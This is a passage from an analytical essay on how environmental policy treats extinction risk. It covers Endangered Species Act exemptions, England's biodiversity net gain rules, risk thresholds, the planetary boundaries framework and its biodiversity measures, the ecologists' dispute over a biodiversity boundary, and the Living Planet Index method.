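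The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the United States was at war with Iran (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). His concern had some basis. In 2024 a court struck down the wildlife review that covered Gulf drilling, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could halt operations. The agency finished the new review in time, so no gap occurred. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that Hegseth acknowledged drilling was not facing a halt at the time. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, which puts the opponents' case, says the Act had not led to the denial of a single permit. On this evidence, the exemption removed a legal risk to production, but no one showed that the cost of protecting the whale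 was unacceptable.

The order keeps the precautions that were already part of the drilling programme, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no comparable committee, still applies. But measures that only the Endangered Species Act required are no longer enforceable, according to Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*. Several lawsuits against the exemption were pending when they wrote in July.

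The administration also wants to weigh economic costs earlier, which matters because a ban protects only species that are listed. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) describes four proposed rule changes that would give officials more room to consider economic effects in decisions about protecting species.

### Irreplaceable habitats in England

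England combines a summed metric with an exclusion. Rules that took effect in February 2024 require most larger developments to leave habitats at least 10% better off, a policy called biodiversity net gain. Developers measure habitats in units:

units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

A hectare of grassland with medium distinctiveness (4), moderate condition (2) and no special strategic significance (1) is worth 8 units. A developer who destroys it must provide 8.8 units on the site or elsewhere. The rules already restrict some swaps. For example, anyone who destroys a highly distinctive habitat must normally replace it with the same type.

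The rules are stricter for irreplaceable habitats, which are very difficult or very slow to recreate. The official list includes ancient woodland, blanket bog and limestone pavement. A developer who destroys one can't offset the loss with units from other habitats, and has to agree on separate compensation with the planning authority. Under national policy, authorities should also refuse permission unless there are "wholly exceptional reasons", such as a major infrastructure project whose public benefit would clearly outweigh the loss.

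Officials therefore still weigh the loss, but outside the metric and under a stricter test. If the mountain springs were on such a list, the dam's developer could no longer offset the damage by restoring 200 square kilometres of habitat somewhere else. Officials would still have to decide whether the dam's benefits were exceptional enough to justify the loss.

The list also protects habitat types rather than species. If a beetle species lived in only one ordinary meadow, the metric would treat that meadow like any other of the same type and condition, and the beetle's protection would depend on separate wildlife law. The list works best for species that depend on rare, old habitats. It is easy to apply because inspectors can recognize a limestone pavement without knowing what lives there.

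### When extinction is only a risk

The mountain dam is an easy case for a ban because the snail is certain to die out. Most projects only change the chance of an extinction.

Suppose a new hospital would save 500 lives a year, but its delivery lorries add a one-in-a-billion chance of spreading a fungus that wipes out a rare frog. Under lexical priority, the government has to compare the chances of extinction first, so it must reject the hospital. At a natural extinction rate of 0.1 to 2 E/MSY, an average species faces that much risk every four hours to four days. Almost every decision changes some species' chances by at least that much, so two options would practically never tie on extinction risk, and the government would practically never get to consider the lives saved.

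An absolute ban has a different problem. If it covers any risk of extinction, it can forbid both building the hospital and leaving the site as it is, since leaving it also carries some risk. If it covers only extinctions that are certain to happen, it allows a project with a 99.9% chance of causing one.

The natural solution is a threshold, and the Endangered Species Act has one. Since Congress changed the wording of section 7 in 1979, agencies have had to ensure their actions are "not likely" to jeopardize a species, though the Act gives no number for "likely".

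Suppose lawmakers allow any project with no more than a 0.1% chance of wiping out a species. If 1,000 projects each pose an independent 0.1% risk to the same snail species, the chance that it dies out is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, even though every project is legal. If each project threatens a different species, the chance of losing at least one is also 63%, and on average one dies out. Developers could also get around the limit by splitting a project with a 0.5% risk into ten stages with a risk of about 0.05% each.

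In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection against absolute moral prohibitions in general. A threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, and it isn't clear what someone who could do both should do.

### Repairing the threshold

Lawmakers could lower the threshold. To keep the combined risk from 1,000 projects to 1%, each could add no more than about 0.001%. No model of a snail population is precise enough to distinguish a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.01%, so officials couldn't check whether a project met the limit. Lawmakers would also need to know in advance how many projects were coming.

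They could instead ignore any risk smaller than the natural one, which is about 0.001% to 0.02% per century for an average species. This threshold is less arbitrary than most, and it lets the government build the hospital. But 1,000 projects that each added 0.02% to a species' risk would together create an 18% chance of extinction, so the total added risk needs a limit as well.

A cap on the combined risk to each species deals with accumulation directly. American regulators already do something similar when they consider a project's effects together with the species' existing condition and other expected harms. With a cap of 1%, ten projects with a 0.1% risk each would use up nearly all of the allowance. The government would have to refuse an eleventh, even if it was no more dangerous than the others. The cap stops developers from gaining by splitting projects, but someone has to decide how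 to share out the limited allowance. Planetary boundaries raise the same difficulty on a global scale.

Supporters of the safe minimum standard can set a target for the population instead of judging each project separately. Bishop and Scott accept that survival is never certain and say the standard should secure it "with very high probability". In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer tentatively defined a minimum viable population as one with a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Across many species, a 1% risk per 1,000 years comes to about 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), which is between five and 100 times the natural rate. If 8 million species all just met Shaffer's standard, about 80 would die out every year.

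The remaining option is to count a risk in proportion to its size, so that a 0.1% chance of extinction counts a thousandth as much as a certain one. Splitting a project then gains nothing, and tiny risks count for very little. But if the weight on extinction is finite, a large enough benefit can justify a certain extinction, which the ban was meant to prevent. An infinite weight would prevent this, but the one-in-a-billion risk would again block the hospital.

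A government could combine the two by charging for small risks in proportion and refusing any project that it considers likely to cause an extinction. It would build the hospital and reject the mountain dam, which fits how most people seem to feel about small risks and certain losses. One awkward result is that a slight difference in risk could decide whether a project is charged or refused. The government would also need the cap for each species, because otherwise 1,000 projects that each add a small risk could together wipe out the snail. Even with the cap, a government that approves enough small risks to different species will almost certainly wipe some of them out, though no project it approved was likely to do so.

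## The planetary boundaries framework and its measures of biodiversity

A cap on the combined risk to one species requires officials to add up the risks from many small projects. Planetary boundaries extend that approach to the whole Earth. A team led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström proposed nine boundaries in 2009, and researchers published revisions in 2015 and 2023.

### How researchers set a boundary

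Researchers choose a process that helps keep the Earth stable, then choose a measured quantity, called a control variable, in which to state the limit. For the climate, one control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

They also need a baseline, and the framework uses the Holocene, the period of about 11,700 years since the last ice age. *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity’s future on Earth* (Rockström, Donges and colleagues, 2024) states that the average global temperature stayed within about half a degree of 14°C in that time, and that the Holocene is the only epoch certain to be able to support civilization. The baseline for carbon dioxide is the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million (ppm).

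The next step is to estimate how the risk of serious change grows as the variable moves away from the baseline. For carbon dioxide, the zone of increasing risk runs from 350 to 450 ppm. The framework sets the boundary at the cautious end, 350 ppm, and the high-risk line at 450 ppm. In 2009 the high-risk line was 550 ppm. The 2015 team lowered it in response to new research on the dangers of greenhouse gases, but did not change the boundary.

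This method doesn't work for synthetic chemicals and plastics ("novel entities" in the framework) because none existed for most of the Holocene. Researchers instead set the limit at zero release of synthetic chemicals that haven't been adequately tested for safety, which is closer to a rule of conduct than an estimate of what the Earth can absorb.

### Where the science stops

Suppose scientists agree on these invented estimates: the chance of losing a major ice sheet is 5% at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, 20% at 400 ppm and 50% at 450 ppm. Better evidence could correct these scientific estimates. Setting the limit at 350 ppm means accepting a 5% chance but not a 20% chance. Someone who believed every estimate could still prefer 400 ppm, perhaps because it would give poor countries more time to replace coal.

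Rockström and colleagues describe the boundaries as purely biophysical, with no allowance for human needs or feasibility. The advantage is that nobody can relax a limit just because it would be expensive to meet. But the description fits the risk estimates better than the limits, because choosing the cautious end of the uncertainty range is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the Holocene is the baseline largely because it suited people.

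A related project on "safe and just" limits makes one such judgement explicit. Its safe limit for global warming is 1.5°C, but its just limit, based on the same physics, is 1°C because it is also meant to prevent significant harm to people.

A planetary boundary can depend heavily on a statistical convention, as in a recent proposal for a tenth boundary covering the world's ice, snow and frozen ground. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), a guide by a group that makes interactive figures for the framework, describes the proposal, which appeared in *Science* in November 2026. The proposal sets the limit for sea ice at the fifth percentile of the Holocene range, or 19.8 million square kilometres. The area in 2024 was 16.5 million. By definition, a twentieth of the Holocene range falls below that limit, and the first percentile would have given a looser limit from the same data. The proposal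 calls its limits provisional.

They also had to decide how to treat losses that are unavoidable but have not happened yet. Land ice is still slightly above its lower limit, at 27.63 million billion tonnes against 27.48 million billion, but at least 0.64 million billion tonnes will melt even without further warming. They count that ice as lost. Counting species committed to extinction in the same way would make the biodiversity figures worse.

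### Boundaries and tipping points

People choose where to set a planetary boundary, but a tipping point exists whether or not anyone has found it. Tipping points inform some boundaries, including the one for climate. Other boundaries, such as those for land and fresh water, reflect risks that seem to rise gradually. Public summaries often blur this distinction. The glossary of *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), defines boundaries as "thresholds", although Rockström and colleagues write that the two are not synonyms.

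Crossing a boundary does not necessarily trigger sudden change. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 ppm in the late 1980s, and no sudden worldwide change followed. People could also bring it back below 350 ppm, whereas an ice sheet that has started to collapse may keep collapsing even if the air cools. Staying inside a boundary does not guarantee safety either, because if the estimates are wrong, a tipping point could lie inside it.

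The distinction makes boundaries hard to test. The claim is only that crossing a boundary raises risk, so a decade without a disaster after a crossing wouldn't show that the limit was too strict, and a disaster wouldn't show that it was in the right place.

### The current readings

PIK found in 2025 that people had exceeded seven of the nine boundaries, and that all seven were getting worse. The table gives the limits and readings from that year's report.

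| Process | Control variable | Limit | High-risk line | 2025 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| | Extra heating from human activity (watts per m²) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinction rate (E/MSY) | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
| | Plant growth that people appropriate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Land system change | Original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% |
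| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% |
| Nutrient flows | Phosphorus put on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | none | above zero, no figure |
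| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface water | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone depletion | Stratospheric ozone (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |

Forest, aragonite and ozone should stay above their limits, and the other measures should stay below theirs. Only aerosols and ozone are within their limits. The ozone layer is slowly recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

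Ocean acidification joined the list of breached boundaries in 2025. Many corals and molluscs build their skeletons and shells from aragonite, a mineral that is harder to form when its saturation in seawater is lower. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) reports signs of shell damage in pteropods, tiny swimming sea snails.

The next edition, PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), came out on 21 September 2026 and again found seven boundaries transgressed. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four of them in the high-risk zone (climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities). The other three are in the zone of increasing risk.

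### Why the count has risen

Researchers counted three exceeded boundaries in 2009, four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. Figures from Rockström and colleagues and PIK show that each of the four additions came in an edition that also changed the control variable or the limit, so the rising count does not by itself show a steady decline.

| New entry | Reading under the earlier definition | Reading under the new one |
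|---|---|---|
| Land, 2015 | Cropland 11.7% of land, limit 15% | Forest 62% of original, limit 75% |
| Fresh water, 2023 | Use of 2,600 km³ a year, limit 4,000 | River flow disturbed on 18.2% of land, limit 10.2% |
| Novel entities, 2023 | No limit | Some untested releases, limit zero |
| Ocean acidification, 2025 | Saturation 2.80, limit 2.75 | Saturation 2.84, limit 2.86 |

Ocean acidification is the clearest case. The boundary is 80% of the pre-industrial aragonite saturation level, and PIK raised its estimate of that level from 3.44 to about 3.58. With the old estimate, the 2025 reading would have been inside the boundary.

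The crossings may still be real. If the new estimate is better, the ocean probably crossed its boundary some years before anyone noticed. Several pressures have also grown under unchanged definitions, which is better evidence of decline than the number of boundaries crossed. Carbon dioxide rose from 387 ppm in the 2009 assessment to 423 ppm in 2025, and forest cover fell from 62% of its original extent in the 2015 assessment to 59%.

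The same caution applies to the newest figures. Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026) puts remaining forest at 64% against a limit of 78%, and people's share of plant growth at 21%. These figures probably differ from earlier ones because definitions or data changed, since the limit for forest moved too. Forests can't have grown back by five percentage points in a year, nor can people have given up almost a third of their share of plant growth. Globaïa warns that readings can move between editions because of changes in the science rather than in the planet.

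### The extinction rate of 2009

The original framework measured biodiversity only by the extinction rate. Its baseline was an estimated natural rate of about 1 extinction per million species-years (E/MSY). The limit was set at ten times that rate, 10 E/MSY, although no one had found a point at which extinctions destabilize the Earth. The zone of increasing risk ran from this limit to a high-risk line at 100 E/MSY, a tenfold range. By comparison, the top of the carbon dioxide zone is less than a third higher than the bottom.

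The team that proposed the planetary boundaries in 2009 knew that extinctions were a weak measure of biodiversity. They wanted to measure how biodiversity helps ecosystems withstand shocks, but scientists couldn't yet do that, so the team used extinctions as a substitute. Some ecologists have since rejected the idea of a global limit for biodiversity.

If there are 8 million species, a rate of 10 E/MSY means about 80 extinctions a year, so the mountain dam would account for roughly one eightieth of the annual limit. A limit on the rate also allows losses to accumulate from year to year.

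The estimated extinction rate has barely changed since the framework began. Every version put it above 100 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). PIK's 2025 assessment gives a range of 100 to 1,000, the same range that *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* quotes from the 2015 version. Extinctions take decades to confirm, so researchers can't update this estimate every year as they do for carbon dioxide. PIK says the state of the biosphere has "persisted or slightly worsened" since 2024, but the extinction figures can't show whether it worsened or stayed the same.

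Recorded extinctions of land vertebrates give a much lower rate, about 19 E/MSY, but the record includes centuries when nobody was monitoring most of the species. In 2014 Stuart Pimm and colleagues counted each species only from the year scientists described it, and estimated roughly 100 E/MSY for the best-known groups. At that rate, there would be 800 extinctions a year among 8 million species, mostly of undescribed species. That is almost as many as the 935 extinctions that IUCN has documented since 1500.

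Both estimates are above the boundary of 10 E/MSY, so the finding that people have exceeded it is fairly secure for land vertebrates as a whole. The claim that the rate is in the high-risk zone is less secure. Without species that live only on islands, the recorded rate for land vertebrates is about 6 E/MSY, inside the boundary.

### The Biodiversity Intactness Index of 2015

A 2015 update to the framework renamed the boundary "biosphere integrity". It also split the boundary into genetic diversity, which represents life's long-term capacity to adapt and persist, and functional diversity, which represents what living things do now, such as storing carbon and moving water. This split resembles the recommendation that LCA track extinctions separately from how well ecosystems function.

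"Planetary boundaries: Guiding human development on a changing planet" (2015) kept the extinction rate as its measure of genetic diversity, with a long-term aim of about 1 E/MSY, while describing the rate as inaccurate and slow to respond. The paper's preferred measure was how much evolutionary variety the surviving species represent, but the global data didn't exist.

For functional diversity they provisionally chose the Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII), which Robert Scholes and Reinette Biggs had introduced in 2005. The index estimates how abundant wild species are, on average, compared with their numbers before modern land use:

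BII = sum of (species richness × area × remaining abundance) ÷ sum of (species richness × area)

The sums cover every combination of species group, ecosystem and land use. Suppose three quarters of a region is intact and the rest is farmland, where populations are 40% of their former size. If both parts would naturally hold the same number of species, the BII is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85, or 85%.

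The limit was 90%, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30%. The zone was this wide because the researchers had very little idea how far abundance could fall before the Earth's functioning suffered. They had a figure only for southern Africa, which was 84%. In 2016 Tim Newbold and colleagues estimated a similar average for the world's land, with 58% of the land surface below the limit.

An average of this kind changes little when a species goes extinct. If the mountain snail is one of 1,000 equally weighted species, its disappearance lowers the index by at most 0.1 percentage points, which slight increases in a few common bird species can offset.

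Rockström and colleagues give different reasons for dropping the index from the framework. It depended on experts to judge how abundant species used to be, which they cannot do for many ecosystems, including the ocean. It also correlated poorly with human disturbance of the Earth system.

### The share of plant growth, 2023

The current functional measure is human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). Net primary production is the carbon that plants take from the air by photosynthesis, minus what they use themselves. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) proposed HANPP as the control variable in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* because net primary production feeds nearly everything else alive.

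People appropriate plant growth by harvesting it and by reducing how much grows:

HANPP = (potential growth − actual growth) + harvest

Suppose natural forest on one hectare would fix 10 tonnes of carbon a year. A wheat field on the same land fixes 7 tonnes, and the farmer takes or destroys 5. The appropriation is (10 − 7) + 5 = 8 tonnes, which leaves 2 tonnes for other living things. If fertilizer raises growth to 9 tonnes and the farmer still takes or destroys 5, the appropriation falls to 6, even though more nitrogen may wash into rivers. The framework has a separate limit for nitrogen, which should account for that damage.

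Researchers add up these amounts worldwide and divide by plant growth in the Holocene, which was about 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The 10% limit is about 5.5 billion tonnes a year, according to *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems*. The 2023 value of 30% is therefore about 16.5 billion tonnes.

The percentage depends on the denominator. Extra carbon dioxide has made plants grow faster, and the same paper puts the additional uptake at more than 15 billion tonnes a year. Including it in the denominator would reduce the 30% to less than 24%. Such a change could explain much of the apparent fall to 21% in 2026. The framework reserves the extra growth for ecosystems because it helps to slow climate change, which is a sensible reason to keep the Holocene figure as the denominator.

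Nobody has found a sudden change at 10% either. Wong Hearing (2026) dates the crossing of this limit to the late 19th century, when the world had about 1.5 billion people. Returning to the limit now would mean cutting appropriation by two thirds while feeding more than 8 billion. This is an extreme example of setting limits without considering feasibility.

HANPP is much easier to measure than the BII, because analysts can combine harvest statistics with models of plant growth. But it contains even less information about species. For example, on an uninhabited island where rats have eaten every native bird, HANPP is close to zero. The extinction rate is therefore the framework's only measure of irreversible loss.

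*Safe and just Earth system boundaries* measures the biosphere by area instead. It proposes keeping 50–60% of the world's land as largely intact natural areas, partly to halt extinctions. Governments can act on an area target more easily than on either of the other measures, but whether it protects the snail depends on which land they keep intact.

### Mapping the functional boundary

A world average can't show where people take too much. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) maps the functional half of the boundary for every year since 1600. It uses LPJmL, a computer model that simulates vegetation and its flows of water, carbon and nitrogen on a half-degree grid of latitude and longitude.

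For each grid cell they calculated HANPP and a second indicator, EcoRisk. EcoRisk estimates how far climate change and land use have shifted the vegetation, and its water, carbon and nitrogen balances, from their earlier state. A high value suggests a risk that the ecosystem will become unstable.

To set local limits, they then compared both indicators with other measures of ecosystem health for which researchers had already proposed critical levels, and looked for the values that matched best. According to PIK's *Biointegrity data viewer*, a cell leaves the safe zone when HANPP passes 5% or EcoRisk passes 0.35, and the high-risk zone starts at a HANPP of 23% or an EcoRisk of 0.55.

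By these standards, 60% of the world's land is outside the safe zone and 38% is at high risk, according to PIK's *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* (2025). The figures for 1900 were 37% and 14%. The worst-affected areas are mainly in Europe, Asia and North America, where farming has replaced much of the natural vegetation. Worrying changes had begun in the middle latitudes by 1600, long before greenhouse gases noticeably warmed the climate.

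The study's main strength is that it applies the same model and limits to every year of a long record. The increase since 1900 is more informative than the 60% itself, which depends on where the local limits lie. The local limit for HANPP is half the global one, so if people appropriated exactly 7% of plant growth everywhere, the world would be within the global boundary even though every place exceeded the local limit.

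The map also can't show extinctions. The model simulates broad types of plants, not individual species, and near the equator each grid cell covers about 3,000 square kilometres. The reservoir behind the mountain dam would take up about a three-thousandth of one cell.

### No offsets between processes

An aggregate metric could combine these readings by dividing each by its limit and adding the results. Nitrogen would then score 165 ÷ 62, or 2.7, and aerosols 0.063 ÷ 0.10, or 0.63. If governments cut the aerosol reading to 0.03, the total would fall by 0.33, and farmers could fix another 20 million tonnes of nitrogen a year without raising the total above its original level.

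The planetary boundaries framework doesn't allow this exchange, because each process has its own limit. Nitrogen is already over its limit, so the extra nitrogen takes it further over, and spare room for aerosols doesn't offset that. Likewise, repairing the ozone layer can't make up for extinctions. This is the framework's main difference from a sum, and it avoids the need to value species in terms of ozone.

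The two measures also rank the dams in opposite order. The mountain dam might remove 500 tonnes of carbon a year in plant growth by flooding one square kilometre, while the lowland dam would remove 25,000 tonnes if it halved growth across its 100 square kilometres. The lowland dam is therefore 50 times worse by HANPP, but only the mountain dam does any harm by the extinction rate. The framework has no way of combining the two results, and since people have already exceeded both limits, it doesn't show which dam to build.

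Offsetting is still possible within each control variable. The extinction rate counts all species equally, so saving a frog species can offset the loss of a snail species. The global figure for forests is a weighted average, so regrowth in Europe could mask losses in the tropics. The 2015 version dealt with this by also setting separate limits for tropical, temperate and boreal forests. Nobody has set separate extinction limits for snails and frogs, and a limit for every species would amount to the absolute ban on extinctions.

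The count of seven crossed boundaries is itself an aggregate. It gives ocean acidification, which is less than 1% past its limit, the same weight as the extinction rate, which is at least ten times its limit. It also wouldn't change if the extinction rate doubled.

### When the processes interact

Separate limits are not enough because the processes affect one another. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026 Figures* (2026) maps 64 ways in which a change in one affects another. Deforestation, species loss and warming all make the Amazon more likely to turn into a landscape with few trees, and losing the forest would release carbon.

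A planetary boundary may be safe only if people stay within the others. Rockström and colleagues say that exceeding the limits for land, fresh water, nutrients and the biosphere lowers the amount of warming that is safe. As a made-up example, if each percentage point of forest cover below the 75% limit lowered the safe level of carbon dioxide by 2 ppm, then with forest cover at 59% the safe level would be 318 ppm instead of 350. Researchers don't yet have reliable figures for most of these effects.

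Interactions between boundaries therefore bring back a limited form of exchange, since restoring forest would allow somewhat more carbon dioxide than leaving the land cleared. This exchange rate is a physical quantity that scientists could in principle measure, whereas a price or a weight in a summed score depends on how much people value forests.

Progress on one process can also make another worse. Some aerosols cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so cleaning the air removes some of that cooling. Growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon from burning them could lower carbon dioxide, but it would increase the share of plant growth that people use. An assessment of carbon alone would not include this harm.

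Many of these effects act on biosphere integrity. PIK lists changes in six of the other eight processes among the causes of its decline, so staying within those limits would prevent some extinctions, but not all. Invasive species, the main cause of extinctions so far, have no boundary of their own, so rats could continue to wipe out island birds even if every other limit were met.

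## The dispute over whether biodiversity has a planetary boundary

Some ecologists who regard species loss as a serious problem reject a planetary limit for it. In 2018 Montoya, Donohue and Pimm argued in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* that nobody has defined a dangerous global extinction rate and that there is no evidence of a global threshold. They also warned that calling some amount of loss safe encourages people to cause it. Three of the framework's leading researchers, Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen, replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. Both sides then wrote again, and neither changed its position much.

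### Defining a dangerous rate

Calculating an extinction rate requires choosing a period to average over and a group of species to count. Montoya and colleagues give the example of Hawaii, where Polynesian settlers eliminated so many species that even the global extinction rate for a decade would have been exceptional. They ask why losing species found only on those islands would cause a worldwide collapse, and why the speed of the losses should matter rather than the total.

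The extinction rate depends heavily on the period and the group of species over which it is measured. If five Hawaiian bird species died out in a single year and no other bird species died out for a century, the rate among the world's roughly 10,000 bird species would be 500 E/MSY over that year, 50 over the decade and 5 over the century. The one-year rate is fifty times the limit of 10, while the century rate is within it. Among 8 million species of all kinds, the same five extinctions would come to only 0.6 E/MSY even in the worst year.

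In their rejoinder, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm complain that the biodiversity boundary has no defined units. In *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen answer that the 2015 version of the framework defines its terms and lists control variables, limits and current values. They are right that a limit of 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) has a unit, but the unit doesn't specify the period over which to average the extinction rate.

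The rejoinder also says that land-use change, the main driver of extinctions, is far from reaching its own boundary in any version of the framework. This was out of date, because the 2015 version had found that too little forest remained to stay within that boundary.

The question about speed is harder to answer. At 10 E/MSY, 1% of species die out every thousand years, and at 100 E/MSY, 1% die out every century. If total loss is what matters, a world that loses 1% in one century and then stops is better off after 2,000 years than a world that stays at the limit of 10 E/MSY, which will have lost 2%.

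### The search for a global threshold

Montoya and colleagues accept that some regional physical processes have thresholds, and that models of single populations can have them too. But they say that neither theory nor data support the idea that ecosystems stop working properly below a certain level of biodiversity.

Rockström's team replied on the Stockholm Resilience Centre site that they had never claimed a planetary tipping point for biodiversity. They assume there isn't one, and include biodiversity because living things help regulate the climate and the flows of water and nutrients. Much of the critique therefore disputes a claim that the framework's papers don't make.

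The critics had some excuse, though, because they quote a 2015 talk in which Rockström called the collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery "a very precise tipping point". The reply dismisses a 2017 talk as unrelated to the framework, but the 2015 talk had "Planetary Boundaries" in its title. The reply also mentions emerging research suggesting that a planetary tipping point for biodiversity may exist after all.

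That research goes back to 2012, when Anthony Barnosky and colleagues argued in *Nature* that a sudden worldwide shift was plausible. Local ecosystems can flip from one state to another, and Barnosky's team suggested that the change could spread once people had transformed enough land. That year the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, reviewed the nine boundaries and found no global threshold for six of them, including biodiversity loss. Rockström's team called that review "error-filled" and said it confused boundaries with thresholds.

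Barry Brook and colleagues asked in 2013 what a worldwide shift on land would require. Either the pressures and the responses would have to be similar everywhere, or a change on one continent would have to spread strongly to the others. They thought land ecosystems mostly met neither condition, so the world as a whole would change smoothly even if individual places flipped. Imagine 1,000 lakes that each turn murky suddenly, but at different phosphorus levels. As phosphorus rises, the number of clear lakes falls gradually from 1,000 to zero, and no level stands out as the point of collapse. (The Breakthrough review and this paper shared an author, Linus Blomqvist, so they aren't fully independent.)

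Terry Hughes and colleagues replied that sudden shifts in ecosystems are well documented. They are, but most don't show a threshold for biodiversity. Lake Veluwe, for example, lost its plants because of phosphorus, and the loss of species was mainly a result of that shift. To find a biodiversity threshold, researchers would need cases where removing species came first and a sudden change followed.

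The best case for a global threshold is that the climate connects continents. If enough of the Amazon died, the carbon it released would warm forests everywhere. Montoya and colleagues don't rule this out, since they deny only that the land biosphere has a global threshold in isolation. But forest area or carbon would then be a better warning measure than a count of extinct species, because a forest can lose many rare beetles without releasing much carbon.

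In 2014 Georgina Mace and colleagues suggested three measures as better suited to a biodiversity boundary than the extinction rate: the evolutionary variety of surviving species, the range of functions that species perform, and the condition and extent of the world's major ecosystems. Rockström and colleagues say this work led them to split the boundary into genetic and functional diversity. Montoya and colleagues cite the same paper against them, arguing that such measures can only be established locally. Researchers can add up local measures, as they do for forests, but that doesn't show that the world has a limit, which would require a loss in one place, such as Borneo, to matter elsewhere.

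### A limit on a slope

In a reply that the critics quote, Rockström's team compared a tipping point to a cliff and a planetary boundary to "the fence near the cliff". The comparison suits ice sheets but not biodiversity, because the same team assumes that biodiversity has no tipping point.

Montoya and colleagues go too far in concluding that without thresholds the limits are arbitrary and give no insight. The risk of killing a pedestrian rises smoothly with a car's speed, and towns still have good reason to set speed limits. A limit is easier to enforce than an instruction to weigh the added risk of driving faster, and it stops many small increases from adding up. If the damage from extinctions is permanent and poorly understood, there is also a good case for setting the limit low and relaxing it later if the evidence allows.

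If damage increases gradually with the extinction rate, there is no natural place to set the limit. If there were a threshold somewhere between 40 and 60 E/MSY beyond which damage rose sharply, nearly everyone who wanted to avoid crossing it would agree to stay below 40, whatever else they cared about. But if each extra 1 E/MSY reduced the productivity of the world's ecosystems by 0.1%, someone who would accept a 1% reduction would set the limit at 10, and someone who would accept 3% would set it at 30. Evidence would still matter, because if the damage turned out to be twice as large, both people should halve their limits.

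Weinkle, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's journal, calls the framework "inherently arbitrary" and objects that it presents a moral philosophy in technical form. The second objection is stronger, because a chart of nine scientific limits makes it easy to overlook how much the choice of 10 E/MSY depends on the risk people are willing to take.

### Whether limits license loss

Critics worry that, in policy, the idea of a "safe operating space" makes growth up to the limit look acceptable. It also suggests that people did little harm before they crossed the limit, although they had been wiping out species for tens of thousands of years. And if people cross the limit without visible disaster, they may conclude that they can carry on.

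Rockström's team found this astonishing. They point out in the Stockholm Resilience Centre reply that extinctions are already 10 to 100 times above the limit, so respecting it would require huge changes in how people use land and sea. They estimate that the land and biodiversity boundaries together mean keeping about half of the world's land natural. After governments brought the ozone layer back within its boundary, they didn't start making the banned chemicals again. The critics also praise the Aichi targets, adopted by governments in 2010, which included protecting 17% of the land. If a limit of 10 E/MSY encourages people to relax once they reach it, a target of 17% does too.

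The comparison with the 17% target is fair. But the critics also praise an Aichi target to prevent the extinction of known threatened species, which allows none of those species to be lost, while the boundary permits about 80 extinctions a year indefinitely. The ozone example is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals 22 years before anyone proposed planetary boundaries, and they were not trying to use up a safe allowance.

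Neither side offers much evidence about how people respond to such limits. The critics' main example is European forestry. Advice on making forests more resilient, meant to protect timber supplies from a tipping point, encouraged thinning and planting hardy trees, which harmed old trees and the species that need them. The example shows that a badly chosen goal can harm wildlife, but it doesn't show people using up a permitted number of extinctions.

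The objection is hypothetical while the global extinction rate remains above the limit. It matters more for groups that seem to be within the limit, such as land vertebrates that don't live only on islands, because a government could read their low recorded rate as permission to lose more of them. Rockström's team says the framework complements conservation rules and doesn't replace them. That is probably the best safeguard, since a government that followed both could still refuse to flood the snail's habitat.

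### How the Living Planet Index works

Pimm returned to the dispute in February 2026 with counts of African animals. The counts came from the database behind the Living Planet Index (LPI), which the Zoological Society of London calculates and the conservation group WWF publishes every two years. The index tracks vertebrate populations, each defined as one species monitored in one place.

Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, explain the method. For each population, they estimate the change from one year to the next on a logarithmic scale:

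change = log₁₀(number next year ÷ number this year)

They average these changes across the populations of each species, then across species, then across groups and regions. Groups with more known species get more weight, to make up for the large number of studies of birds and mammals in rich countries. The average change gives the next value of the index:

index next year = index this year × 10^(average change)

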